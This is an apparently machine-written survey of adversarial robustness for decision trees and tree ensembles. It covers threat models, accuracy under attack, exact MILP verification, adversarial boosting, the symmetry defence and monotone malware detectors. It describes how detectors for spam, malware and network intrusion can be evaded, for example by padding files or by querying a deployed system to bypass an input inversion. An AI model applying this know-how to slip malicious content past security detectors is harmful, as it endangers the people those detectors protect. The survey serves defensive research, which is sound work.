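# Robust training of decision trees and tree ensembles against evasion

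## Decision trees, evasion and the measures of robustness

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests called splits. Each split compares one feature of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. A small tree is easy to read. Ensembles, which combine tens or hundreds of trees, are harder to read but are among the most accurate models for tabular data, which has one column per feature. Common uses include detecting fraud, spam and malware.

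Decision trees that detect spam or malware attract opponents. A spammer can reword a message, and a malware author can pad a file, until the detector lets it through. Evasion means changing an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Robust training aims to produce trees that such changes rarely fool. It is needed largely because of how ordinary trees are grown.

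### Growing trees and combining them

Finding the best possible tree for a dataset is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. The standard algorithms, CART and ID3, therefore work greedily, one split at a time. Vos (2025) describes CART in *Decision Tree Learning*. At each node, CART sorts the training points by every feature in turn and places a candidate threshold midway between each pair of neighbouring values. It scores all the candidates, splits the points at the best one and repeats the process on each side. It stops when a node holds a single class or too few points, or when the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf predicts the majority class of its training points.

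The score measures how well a split separates the classes. Write pₖ for the share of a node's points that belong to class k. Two measures of how mixed the node is are in common use:

Gini impurity = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

If a split divides a node S into a left part L and a right part R, and I stands for either measure, the gain from the split is

Gain = I(S) − (|L|/|S|)·I(L) − (|R|/|S|)·I(R)

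CART uses the Gini impurity. ID3 uses entropy, and the gain is then called information gain. A node with five spam messages and five ordinary ones has a Gini impurity of 0.5. Suppose a split sends three ordinary messages left and the other seven right. The left side is pure and scores 0, the right side scores 1 − (5/7)² − (2/7)² ≈ 0.41, and their weighted average is about 0.29, so the gain is 0.21. With entropy, the same split gains about 0.40 bits. The choice between the two measures seldom matters. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) cites a comparison in which they behaved differently in only 2% of cases.

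A random forest trains many trees and combines their outputs by averaging or voting. Each tree is trained on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the training set. The sample is as large as the training set but contains only about two thirds of its distinct points. At each node, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features, typically the square root of the total number. The trees therefore make different mistakes, some of which cancel when their outputs are combined.

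Gradient boosting trains its trees one after another. It starts from a constant prediction f₀. In round m it computes, for each training point, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the current prediction, which is the direction in which that prediction ought to move. It fits a regression tree Tₘ to these values and adds a fraction of it:

fₘ(x) = fₘ₋₁(x) + α·Tₘ(x)

The learning rate α is a small constant such as 0.1. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, also takes the second derivative of the loss into account. Let A be the sum of the first derivatives over the points on one side of a split and B the sum of the second derivatives. The score of the split is then

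½·[A_L²/(B_L + λ) + A_R²/(B_R + λ) − (A_L + A_R)²/(B_L + B_R + λ)] − γ

where λ penalises large leaf values and γ penalises extra leaves.

An attacker can treat forests and boosted trees in much the same way. Both map an input to one leaf in each tree, add up the values of those leaves to get a score f(x), and predict the class from the sign of that score.

### Why small changes flip decisions

Split scores such as Gini impurity and information gain depend only on how many points of each class fall on each side of the threshold, not on how far the points are from it. A threshold that passes very close to fifty points scores as well as one with a wide empty margin if the class counts on each side are the same. The midpoint rule centres the threshold within its gap, but the gap can be tiny on a feature with thousands of distinct values.

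Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the problem with ten points on a plane. A horizontal split classifies eight of them correctly, so greedy training selects it. But every point lies near that line, and an attacker who can move each point within a small square around its original position can reduce the accuracy to zero. A vertical split classifies only seven points correctly, but all seven remain correctly classified under the same attack.

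Combining trees into an ensemble does not remove this weakness. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from handwritten 6s. The boosted trees misclassified 0.25% of the test images and the random forest 0.20%, about as few as the best of the other models. These two models were also the easiest to evade on every measure of change tested.

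Deeper trees seem to be easier to evade. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) searched for the size of input change that lets attacks overturn a tenth of an ordinary random forest's correct predictions. On three of their larger or more complex datasets, that size shrank as the trees got deeper, while a small dataset showed no clear pattern. Beyond a certain point, the number of trees had little effect on any dataset.

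### What the attacker can change

A threat model is a statement of which changes to an input the attacker can make. Most research states it as a distance between the original input x and the changed input x′, together with a perturbation budget ε that the distance may not exceed. Four distances recur:

- L0 is the number of features that differ. It suits an attacker who can reach only a few features but can set those to anything.
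- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any one feature, maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. The attacker may move every feature at once, each by at most ε.

Most work on trees uses L∞ because the inputs within an L∞ budget form a box, as do the inputs that reach a given leaf. Each feature can move by ε independently of the others, so a training algorithm needs only the feature being split to find the points at a node that the attacker could push across the threshold. These points are called the ambiguity set of the split. Under L1 or L2, the features share one budget, so changing one leaves less for the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that a model that resists L∞ changes can remain vulnerable under other distances. L∞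 is also nearly useless for yes-or-no features because every flip has size 1, so a budget below 1 allows no flips, while a budget of 1 lets the attacker flip every feature.

A single number also describes real attackers poorly. A loan applicant can perhaps inflate a stated income but cannot alter a date of birth on record. Vos and Verwer let the user give each feature its own interval, which can allow no change, only increases, only decreases, or changes in both directions with a different limit for each. The user can also specify which class's samples an attacker can change. In spam filtering, it makes sense to let only the spam change, because spammers want their messages to pass as ordinary mail and nobody wants their ordinary mail to land in the spam folder.

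*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker with a set of rewriting rules and a total budget. Each rule names a feature, a range of values in which the rule applies, an interval of permitted changes and a cost. The attacker may apply rules in any order and as often as the budget allows. Suppose a rule lets an applicant who declares between 0 and 40 weekly hours increase that figure by up to 5, at a cost of 2. With a budget of 4, the applicant can use the rule twice, so 30 hours can become 40. A declared 38 can become 45, by adding 2 and then 5. A declared 41 cannot change, because it lies outside the rule's range.

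Every threat model assigns to each input x a set A(x) of inputs that the attacker can turn it into. The robust loss on a labelled point (x, y) is the largest loss the attacker can cause, which is the maximum of ℓ(h(z), y) over all z in A(x), where h is the model and ℓ is the ordinary loss. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the ordinary losses, while robust training minimises the sum of the robust losses or a computable approximation of it.

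### Accuracy under attack and the distance to a mistake

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. The minimum distortion r* of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. A correctly classified input counts towards adversarial accuracy at budget ε exactly when its r* exceeds ε.

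For example, a model might misclassify one of five test points and have minimum distortions of 0.02, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40 on the other four. Its clean accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. At ε = 0.1, an attacker can change the predictions for the points at 0.02 and 0.05, so two of the five remain correct and adversarial accuracy is 40%. The mean minimum distortion over the four originally correct points is (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.40)/4 = 0.155.

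If the last point's distortion rose from 0.40 to 0.80, mean minimum distortion would rise to 0.255, while adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.1 would not change. The mean can thus improve because a few points that were already safe became safer. Adversarial accuracy depends on which ε the researcher picked. Plotting it for every ε removes that choice, and the area under the curve equals clean accuracy times mean minimum distortion (0.8 × 0.155 = 0.124 with the original distortions).

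Neither kind of number can be compared well across datasets unless the features share a scale, so most papers first rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. Gerlach and colleagues observe that researchers have chosen ε arbitrarily for each dataset. They instead fix the relative loss, 1 − (adversarial accuracy / clean accuracy), at 10% for an ordinary forest and solve for ε. In the five-point example at ε = 0.1, this loss is 50%. Definitions of adversarial accuracy also need checking, because theirs is the share of inputs whose prediction no allowed change can alter, which would include misclassified points whose predictions are stable.

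Certified accuracy is a proven lower bound on adversarial accuracy. It counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly and some procedure has proved that no allowed change can cause a misclassification. If the best proofs for the four correct points guaranteed correctness only up to distances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.30, certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 would be 20%, although adversarial accuracy is 40%.

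### Finding the smallest change exactly

For a single tree, minimum distortion is easy to compute. The tests on the way to a leaf confine each feature to an interval, so the leaf corresponds to a box. The smallest change that brings an input into the box moves each feature that lies outside its interval to the nearest edge. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes this distance for every leaf with a wrong prediction and keeps the smallest. The running time grows linearly with the size of the tree.

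In an ensemble, the attacker has to pick one leaf in every tree, and the boxes of all those leaves must overlap so that a single input can reach them all. Kantchelian and colleagues turned the search for the best combination of leaves into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial and free solvers can find the true optimum of such a program, given enough time. The program has two main kinds of variable and does not represent the changed input directly.

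A predicate variable p is 1 if the changed input passes a given test, such as x₃ < 0.7, and 0 if it fails. Trees that contain the same test share the variable. A leaf variable l is 1 if the changed input ends in a given leaf and 0 otherwise. The constraints ensure that these variables describe an input that could exist.

1. *Tests on the same feature must agree.* An input with x₃ < 0.5 also has x₃ < 0.7. If a feature has thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K, the program demands p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K.
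2. *Each tree has one active leaf.* Its leaf variables sum to 1.
3. *The active leaf must match the tests above it.* For each internal node, the sum of the leaf variables on its "true" side is at most p, and p is at most 1 minus the sum on its "false" side. If p = 1, every leaf on the false side is forced to 0. At the root both inequalities become equalities.
4. *The model must be wrong.* For an input with a negative score, the leaf values of the active leaves must add up to at least 0: Σ vᵢlᵢ ≥ 0.

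The objective, the distance, is also linear in the predicate variables. The thresholds cut each feature into intervals, and the predicates determine which interval the changed value lies in. The closest value to the original in that interval is either the original itself or the nearest edge. The program can compute these distances beforehand and store them as weights. For L2 it minimises the squared distance. For L∞ it minimises an additional variable b, which must be at least as large as the change in every feature.

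The paper's example has a single tree and two features. The root tests x₀ < 2. Inputs that pass are tested on x₀ < 1, which leads to a leaf worth −2 if true and one worth 1 if false. Inputs that fail at the root are tested on x₁ < 1, with leaves worth −1 if true and 2 if false. The input (0, 3) passes both tests on x₀ and scores −2. Raising x₀ by 1 makes the input fail the second test and reach the leaf worth 1. Reaching the leaf worth 2 would require raising x₀ by 2, so the solver returns a minimum distortion of 1. With hundreds of trees the constraints have the same form, but the choice of leaf in one tree limits the choices in the others.

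Users can add their own constraints. For example, if exactly one of several yes-or-no features can hold at a time, one extra equation rules out all impossible inputs. Adversarial accuracy can be computed without finding the smallest change, by replacing the objective with a constraint that the distance stay within ε and checking whether any solution exists. According to Vos, this version runs considerably faster on average.

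### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that evading a tree ensemble is NP-complete, even if the attacker's budget is unlimited and any input with a positive score will do. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to find true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy all the clauses.

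The reduction from 3-SAT turns each variable into a feature that counts as true if its value is above 0.5. Each of the K clauses becomes a tree that tests its three variables one below the other. The one leaf where the clause is false gets the value −K, and all other leaves get 1. An input that satisfies every clause therefore scores K, while an input that violates any clause scores at most −K + (K − 1) = −1. Some input gets a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution, so a fast method for evading every ensemble would also solve every 3-SAT instance fast. Checking a proposed evasion takes only one pass through the trees, so the problem is in NP and therefore NP-complete.

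The result concerns the worst case over all ensembles, and special cases are easier. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues' verification paper bounds the time for an exact check by the smaller of O(n^K) and O((2Kn)^d), which is manageable when there are very few trees or features. For sums of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, Wang and colleagues note that fast exact methods exist under L0 and L∞, but they prove the check NP-complete for every Lp distance in between. The check is hard at those distances because the stumps share one budget, as items do in the knapsack problem. A stump's weight is the share of the budget used by crossing its threshold, its value is how far crossing it lowers the score, and the attacker has to choose the most damaging set that fits the budget. Researchers have since designed larger ensembles that can be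 checked exactly in polynomial time.

NP-completeness also does not mean that typical models are out of reach. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite analyses in which better algorithms and hardware together made MILP solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Solving times still vary enormously between models. In the 2019 tests by Chen and colleagues, the exact program needed 0.012 seconds per input for boosted trees on a small breast-cancer dataset and 68 minutes per input on HIGGS, a large physics dataset. Random forests, with their deep trees, are harder to solve. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), runs of the full program on forests for ten datasets took from 2.7 to 6 hours each. Gerlach and colleagues, who still used the same formulation in 2025, found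 that solving time rises steeply with both depth and number of trees.

Other exact methods may do better. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) also searches for the smallest change that flips a prediction, a nearly identical problem, but does so to explain decisions to the people they affect. Among the exact approaches compared across ten datasets, a constraint programming formulation, which handles intervals and logical conditions directly, performed best overall.

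### What attacks and bounds can establish

When exact search takes too long, researchers often use heuristic attacks, which look for a small harmful change without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. A successful attack proves that the model gets an input within the budget wrong, but a failed attack does not prove that no such input exists, because the search may have missed it. The distance that an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on minimum distortion, and the accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. Suppose that in the five-point example, the smallest change an attack finds for the point with a true distortion of 0.05 is 0.12. At ε = 0.1, the measured accuracy would then be 60% instead of 40%.

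Errors of this kind can be far larger in practice. For ordinary boosted trees under L∞, with features scaled from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues compared the mean distortion found by a general-purpose attack, the exact mean from the MILP, and a proven lower bound.

| Dataset | Attack | Exact | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
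| Handwritten 2 vs. 6 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 |

The attack's estimate of the mean distortion was close to the true value on the breast-cancer data, but about 35 times the true value on web spam. Web spam is the only security dataset in the table, and it is also where relying on the attack would have been most misleading.

Heuristic scores are still used. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) uses three heuristic attacks to score the robustness of random forests and XGBoost models for cybersecurity. For one XGBoost model on network-intrusion data, retraining raised the robustness score by 0.075, 0.045 or 0.081, depending on the attack. Gains against all three attacks are better evidence of robustness than a gain against one, but another attack could still succeed.

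A sound lower bound covers every allowed change at once. The simplest version finds the most harmful leaf that the attacker could reach within the budget in each tree separately, then adds up the values of these leaves. If that total doesn't flip the sign of the score, no allowed change can. The total is usually too pessimistic, because reaching the worst leaves of different trees may require contradictory changes. Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by merging small groups of trees and keeping only combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. Merging can continue until all the trees are merged and the answer is exact, or stop earlier with a valid bound. For a robustly trained ensemble of 200 trees on handwritten digits, they certified 78% accuracy at ε = 0.2 in 12.6 seconds per image, compared with roughly ten minutes for the MILP.

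Wang and colleagues give the standard terms for such procedures. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a vulnerable input as safe, and complete if it also certifies every safe input. The MILP is both if it runs to completion. A lower bound is sound but incomplete, so an input it cannot certify may still be safe. On web spam the bound reached only two thirds of the exact distortion, so certified accuracy can understate a model's robustness.

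## Training on evading examples, from 2015

A direct way to prepare a model for evasion is adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it the right answers for the altered inputs. Researchers had already tried this on neural networks when Kantchelian and colleagues applied it to boosted trees, in a paper that first circulated in 2015. They called their version adversarial boosting.

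### One attack per boosting round

Ordinary boosting fits every tree to the same training points. Adversarial boosting rebuilds the training set before each tree.

1. *Attack the current ensemble.* For each training point x with label y (+1 or −1), search for an altered point x* that differs from x in at most B features and makes the margin y·f(x*) as small as possible. The margin is positive when the ensemble classifies the point correctly and negative when it does not.
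2. *Add the altered points.* Each one keeps the true label of the point it came from, so the training set doubles in size.
3. *Fit the next tree* to the original and altered points together, with the usual gradient step.
4. *Discard the altered points* and return to step 1 with the enlarged ensemble.

Step 1 approximates the maximum inside the robust loss, and it has to be fast. With about 12,000 training points and 1,000 rounds, the method needs almost 12 million altered points. Even at one second each, finding them with the exact program (MILP) would take more than four months. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore search greedily, repeatedly making the single feature change that most increases the ensemble's loss, until the budget runs out.

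Symbolic prediction speeds up the search for the best single change by visiting each node of each tree at most once. It follows both branches of a test, keeps track of the changes the input would need to reach each branch, and abandons any branch that requires changes to two features. At each leaf it reaches, it records which feature must change, the interval the new value must lie in, and the effect on the tree's output. The simpler method is to try a value on each side of every threshold and run the altered input through all the trees each time. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 15 splits each has up to 15,000 thresholds, so one step of that search for one point could take 15 million tree evaluations.

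Suppose a tree first tests x₁ < 0.5. If that is true, it tests x₂ < 0.3 and outputs 1 if true and −1 if false. If x₁ is 0.5 or more, it tests x₂ < 0.8 and outputs 0.5 if true and 2 if false. The input (0.2, 0.6) reaches the leaf with value −1. Lowering x₂ below 0.3 would raise the output by 2, and raising x₁ to 0.5 or more would raise it by 1.5. The procedure skips the leaf with value 2 because reaching it requires changing both features. The algorithm then combines the records from all trees and picks the feature and interval with the largest total effect. For an ensemble with |f| nodes in total, this takes O(|f| log |f|) time, so the time per node no longer grows in proportion to the number of trees.

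The greedy search can miss a damaging combination of changes if no single change does much harm on its own. The model is then never trained on that combination.

### Handwritten 2s and 6s

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on telling handwritten 2s from 6s, a task on which ordinary boosted trees had been easy to evade. The training set had 11,876 images of 784 pixels each. The budget allowed changes to at most 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, which they judged too few to make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. Over 1,000 rounds, they trained the model on more than 11 million altered images, but never on more than 24,000 images at a time. To reach an acceptable error rate, they had to raise the maximum tree depth from 4 to 6. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.01.

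Test error was 0.25% for the ordinary model and 0.20% for the hardened one, or five mistakes versus four on 1,990 test images. The researchers had also tuned both models on those same images. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hardening either lowered or improved accuracy.

The researchers measured robustness on 100 test images by attacking the hardened ensemble with the exact program. The attack was fully adaptive because it used full knowledge of the ensemble. The program had not finished after a day on a six-core machine, so they started it from the greedy search's answer and kept the best evasion it found within an hour.

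Under L0, the distance used in training, the hardened model was harder to evade than all seven other models, including a support vector machine that had previously been the hardest to evade. But it was markedly easier to evade than the ordinary boosted trees under L1, L2 and L∞.

The distances for the hardened model are only upper bounds, while those for the ordinary boosted trees are exact. The hardened model is therefore certainly less robust under L1, L2 and L∞, but its improvement under L0 could be smaller than it appears.

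### Why hardening failed under other distances

Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2019. Boosting never revises a finished tree. Images altered in round 500 can influence the trees from that round onwards, but the first 499 trees still contribute to the score. The first tree gains almost no robustness, because the model attacked in that round gives every image the same prediction, and altering an image cannot change it. Adversarial training of a neural network does not have this problem, because each new batch of altered inputs can adjust the whole network.

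By contrast, their own method, which scores every split by its worst case from the first tree onwards, raised the mean minimum L∞ distortion on the same digits from 0.064 to 0.315. Its accuracy was 99.7%, compared with 99.8% for their ordinary model. Their robust model also had 1,000 trees of depth 6, so the greater depth alone cannot explain why adversarial boosting failed.

Chen and colleagues say only that the early trees "may explain" the failure, and they ran no experiment to isolate the effect. The explanation also seems incomplete, because weak early trees should have reduced resistance to L0 changes too, yet that resistance rose. The kind of change used in training may be part of the cause. Training on images altered under L0 trains the ensemble not to depend on a few pixels, but it does little to prevent thresholds very close to the data.

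Adding training points may itself make a model easier to evade. Lindqvist (2023), in *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, added transformed copies of the training points to nine datasets. On eight of them, the number of splits in the XGBoost models grew by roughly 50% to 100%, and most attacks then needed smaller changes to the input to succeed. Lindqvist hypothesizes that the additional splits divide the input space into smaller regions, which brings the boundaries closer to the data. Adversarial boosting also doubles the training set, so it could have the same effect, but nobody has shown that it does.

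### Retraining detectors on attack examples

Training on altered inputs remains attractive because it needs no change to the algorithm that grows the trees. The simplest version is to attack a finished model once, add the altered points to the training set and train a new model from scratch. All the trees are then trained on the altered points, which removes the problem with the early rounds. But those points were made to exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the new model can have different ones.

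Rajhans and Khawarey trained on evading examples in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, published in July 2026. They used Square Attack, which makes random changes to an input and keeps those that increase the model's loss. It needs the model's scores but no gradients, so it works on trees. They changed each feature of a training point by up to 0.3 standard deviations and added enough altered points to enlarge the training set by a quarter. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack, averaged over limits from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations.

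The largest gain came on a dataset of phishing web addresses, where XGBoost's score under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755 and clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. On network-intrusion data, a random forest's score rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy was still only 0.32 at about half the full budget and 0.07 at the full budget. The forest's score under HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only predicted labels, did not change.

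The random forest for phishing got worse, from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarey suspect that the altered training points were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust, and suggest tuning the size of the changes. The drop may also be partly noise, since the undefended phishing forest scores 0.793 instead of 0.769 in the paper's main comparison, a difference about half the size of the drop.

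The attacks appear to have been run afresh on the retrained models, which gave the attacker some chance to adapt. That chance was modest because Square Attack had only 150 queries per input, and an attacker with more queries might undo much of the gain. The biggest gains were against the attack that had supplied the training examples. Rajhans and Khawarey also retrained models on only two of their four datasets.

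*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, September 2026) reports a much larger reduction. Alatawi studied systems that detect intrusions from records of network traffic, using 6.3 million records, about 18% of them malicious. He ran eight attacks against a neural network, then tested other detectors on the altered malicious records. Transferred attacks work when different models share weaknesses. An attack counted as a success if the detector labelled the record normal.

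Fifteen undefended models let through 56% of the altered records on average. Combining the strongest of them by voting or similar means barely helped, with success rates between 52% and 60%. Alatawi then retrained the individual models on altered records, which she put in a class of their own, so that the models had to tell normal, malicious and adversarial traffic apart. The average success rate fell to 25%. An ensemble built from LightGBM, another widely used boosting program, and trained in the same way brought it down to 3%. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 41%, not 56%.)

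Part of that drop comes from the choice of model. The 56% is an average over fifteen very different classifiers, and attacks succeeded least often against LightGBM even before any hardening. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying a model, got 27% of its records past the final ensemble, while the other seven attacks got none through.

In this experiment the attacker did not adapt. All the altered records came from attacks on the neural network, and the same eight attacks supplied both the training and the test examples. Another classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight had produced a given record, so the attacks leave recognisable traces. The hardened ensemble may have learned to detect those traces, which would not help against an attack that leaves different ones. Alatawi limits her claims to the transfer setting and the attacks she tested. An attack aimed at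 the ensemble itself could do far better, and the reported 3% can't be used to estimate how much better. The attacks also changed feature values directly, without checking whether real network traffic could produce them.

### Noise and random choice

Altering training points with random noise takes less computation than altering them with an attack. The method in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) uses noise to build an ensemble. It starts from any trained classifier and gives each feature two scores, one for how much accuracy drops when the feature's values are shuffled and one for how little accuracy changes when small random noise is added to them. It uses these scores to choose several subsets of features, adds noise to the training data for each subset and trains one classifier per subset. For every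 prediction, it picks some of these classifiers at random and adds up their class probabilities.

The test, published in June 2026, used 600 synthetic points with ten features and compared the method with a support vector machine. It included no tree model as a baseline, so it gives little evidence of how the method would work on forests or boosted trees. The attack repeatedly queried the classifier and used binary search to locate the decision boundary. It succeeded against the support vector machine every time and against the new ensemble in 32.5% of cases. Removing the noise from the ensemble raised that rate only to 36.8%, while removing the feature selection raised it to 51.5%.

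The attacker could query the defended system but did not adapt to its randomness. Binary search relies on consistent answers, so a natural adaptation would be to repeat each query and take the majority answer, but the experiment does not include such an attacker. The paper also reports no limit on how far an input may move, and without a limit an attacker can evade any fixed classifier that assigns both labels. The ensemble without random selection was such a classifier, yet the attack succeeded against it only 35.6% of the time, so the other attempts must have failed because the search did not find an evading input. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they still need real data and comparisons with other robust methods.

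### The symmetry defence

Lindqvist's symmetry defence also trains on altered copies, but it makes them without using an attack. With features scaled from 0 to 1, it inverts each point by replacing every value a with 1 − a, then trains XGBoost on the original and inverted points together. It also inverts each new input before classifying it. The hope is that a change designed to fool the model on the original input will not fool it on the inverted one.

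This can work because XGBoost does not treat an input and its inverse identically. For example, a value equal to a threshold always goes to the right, even when inversion has swapped the two sides. Greedy split selection and approximate thresholds also cause differences.

The results look excellent against attackers unaware of the inversion. On web spam, the model kept 93.5% of its correct classifications after a HopSkipJump attack, compared with 0% for both an ordinary model and a robustly trained one. But the comparison sets no limit on how much an attacker can change an input, so any evasion counts against the robustly trained model. It therefore doesn't measure the main benefit of robust training, which is to force attackers to make larger changes.

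Lindqvist also reports that when the altered inputs go to the same model without being inverted first, accuracy under HopSkipJump and two similar attacks is 0% on all nine datasets. The protection against these attacks comes entirely from the mismatch between the model they target and the system in use.

That mismatch is easy to remove. Inverting an input and then applying a tree ensemble is the same as applying a second ensemble in which each test x < t becomes x > 1 − t. An attacker who queries the deployed system attacks this second ensemble directly and doesn't need to know that the inversion exists.

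Three other attacks, including the exact program, often failed even without the inversion. On the breast-cancer data, the model still classified 90.3% of the inputs correctly after the exact program's attack, while the three label-based attacks evaded the same model every time. If the exact program had run to completion, it would have found an evasion wherever those attacks did, so its failures are not evidence of robustness.

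To counter attackers who know about the defence, Lindqvist adds a second transformation, a mirror flip. The model trains on four versions of each image (original, inverted, flipped, and both) and classifies the same four versions of each new input. The defence assigns a label when at least two classifications agree. Lindqvist's *On the Adversarial Robustness of Decision Trees and a Symmetry Defense* (2025), the later journal version, reports accuracies up to 96 percentage points above those of ordinary and robust models under such attacks.

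This test covers only Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The attacker could start from any of the four versions of an image, but the attacks do not seem to have targeted the final vote. HopSkipJump starts with an input that the system already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. If it had targeted the vote, it would have evaded the system almost every time, but accuracy against it was 84.5% and 96.3% in the 2023 tests. It remains unknown whether the vote resists an attack designed for it. Most tabular data also has no equivalent of a mirror flip, which Lindqvist names as an obstacle to using the defence on such data against informed attackers.

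Because minimum distortions were smaller after training on additional copies, the 2025 paper argues that minimum distortion may be an inadequate measure of robustness, since a model can score better on it after training on fewer samples. But a smaller minimum distortion means that a smaller change is enough to evade the model, whatever the cause, so the finding is at least as much a reason to be cautious about adding training points as a reason to abandon the measure.

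## Monotone tree models for malware detection, from 2018

Training on evading examples gives no assurance against attacks that the examples did not include. A restriction on the model itself provides that assurance against padding, a common way to evade malware detectors by adding harmless content to a malicious file, such as library functions that the program never uses. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) proposed to defeat padding with a monotone model, whose malware score can never fall when certain features rise. If added content can only raise those features, padding cannot hide a file that the model already detects.

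### Features that attackers can change in only one direction

Incer and colleagues started from the yes-or-no features of an earlier malware detector and asked which of them an attacker could easily change without breaking the malware. Importing an extra function or reading an extra file is trivial, but removing an import that the malware relies on means finding another way to do the same job. They kept features that are hard to change in at least one direction and dropped those that attackers can set as they like, such as metadata in the file header and the network addresses a program contacts. They kept eight of the 13 feature categories, some only in part, which left about 100,000 of 200,000 features.

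Incer and colleagues first had to recode several features. The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packer, a tool that hides the contents of a program. An attacker could switch one of these features off by changing packers, so they merged them into a single feature that is 1 if the file uses any packer. They turned counts into yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files. An attacker can easily remove a trusted company's signature but can hardly obtain one, so the signature feature is 1 when the signature is missing.

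### How boosted trees stay monotone

Incer and colleagues trained their model with XGBoost, which can require the score to move in only one direction as any chosen feature increases. For a feature that may only raise the score, XGBoost's *split_evaluator.h* adds two rules to ordinary training.

1. *Reject splits that run the wrong way.* For each candidate split on the feature, the program computes the values of the two new leaves. If the left leaf, which receives the lower feature values, has the higher value, the program sets the gain to minus infinity and so never picks that split.
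2. *Bound all later leaves.* Once a split is in place, the program takes the midpoint m of its two leaf values. No leaf that later grows on the left may exceed m, and none on the right may fall below it. These bounds pass down through all later splits, whatever feature they test.

The first rule is not enough by itself. Suppose a split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, and a later split on the left creates a leaf whose best value is 0.7. Raising the first split's feature could then lower the tree's output from 0.7 to 0.6. The second rule caps the new leaf's value at 0.45.

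Suppose x′ is identical to an input x except that some constrained features are higher. In each tree, the two inputs either reach the same leaf or separate at a split on a constrained feature, where x goes left and x′ goes right. If they separate, the leaf that x reaches has a value of at most m, and the leaf that x′ reaches has a value of at least m. No tree's value is therefore lower for x′ than for x, so the sum isn't lower either, and the guarantee holds.

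This argument does not depend on the training data, on how many features change or on how far they move. The guarantee therefore holds for every input and any amount of padding, while a guarantee for a budget ε covers only changes to a given input within that budget. Verifying the guarantee also requires no solver, however many trees the model has.

The midpoint rule is stricter than it has to be. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, extend the example above by splitting the right side into leaves with values 0.5 and 0.8. The points on the left with a true value of 0.7 lie opposite the 0.8 leaf, so predicting 0.7 for them would not violate the monotonic constraint, but the midpoint rule still caps them at 0.45. A looser rule caps them at 0.5, the lowest value on the right side. A slower method keeps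 track of which leaves lie opposite each other and allows 0.7.

On census data, their best method reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training but by only about 0.1% at its best point. LightGBM now offers three constraint methods, each more precise than the last, and its documentation says that the default "over-constrains the predictions". Constraints can also stop trees from growing. According to XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*, they can rule out every candidate split when the program considers only a limited set of thresholds.

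### The test on a million programs

Incer and colleagues tested the defence on more than 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They labelled a program malicious if at least four products flagged it. For each of five dates in 2013 and 2014, they trained models on 500,000 scans from before that date and tested them on the next 40,000.

On average, the monotone model detected 61.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary XGBoost model with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points depending on the date.

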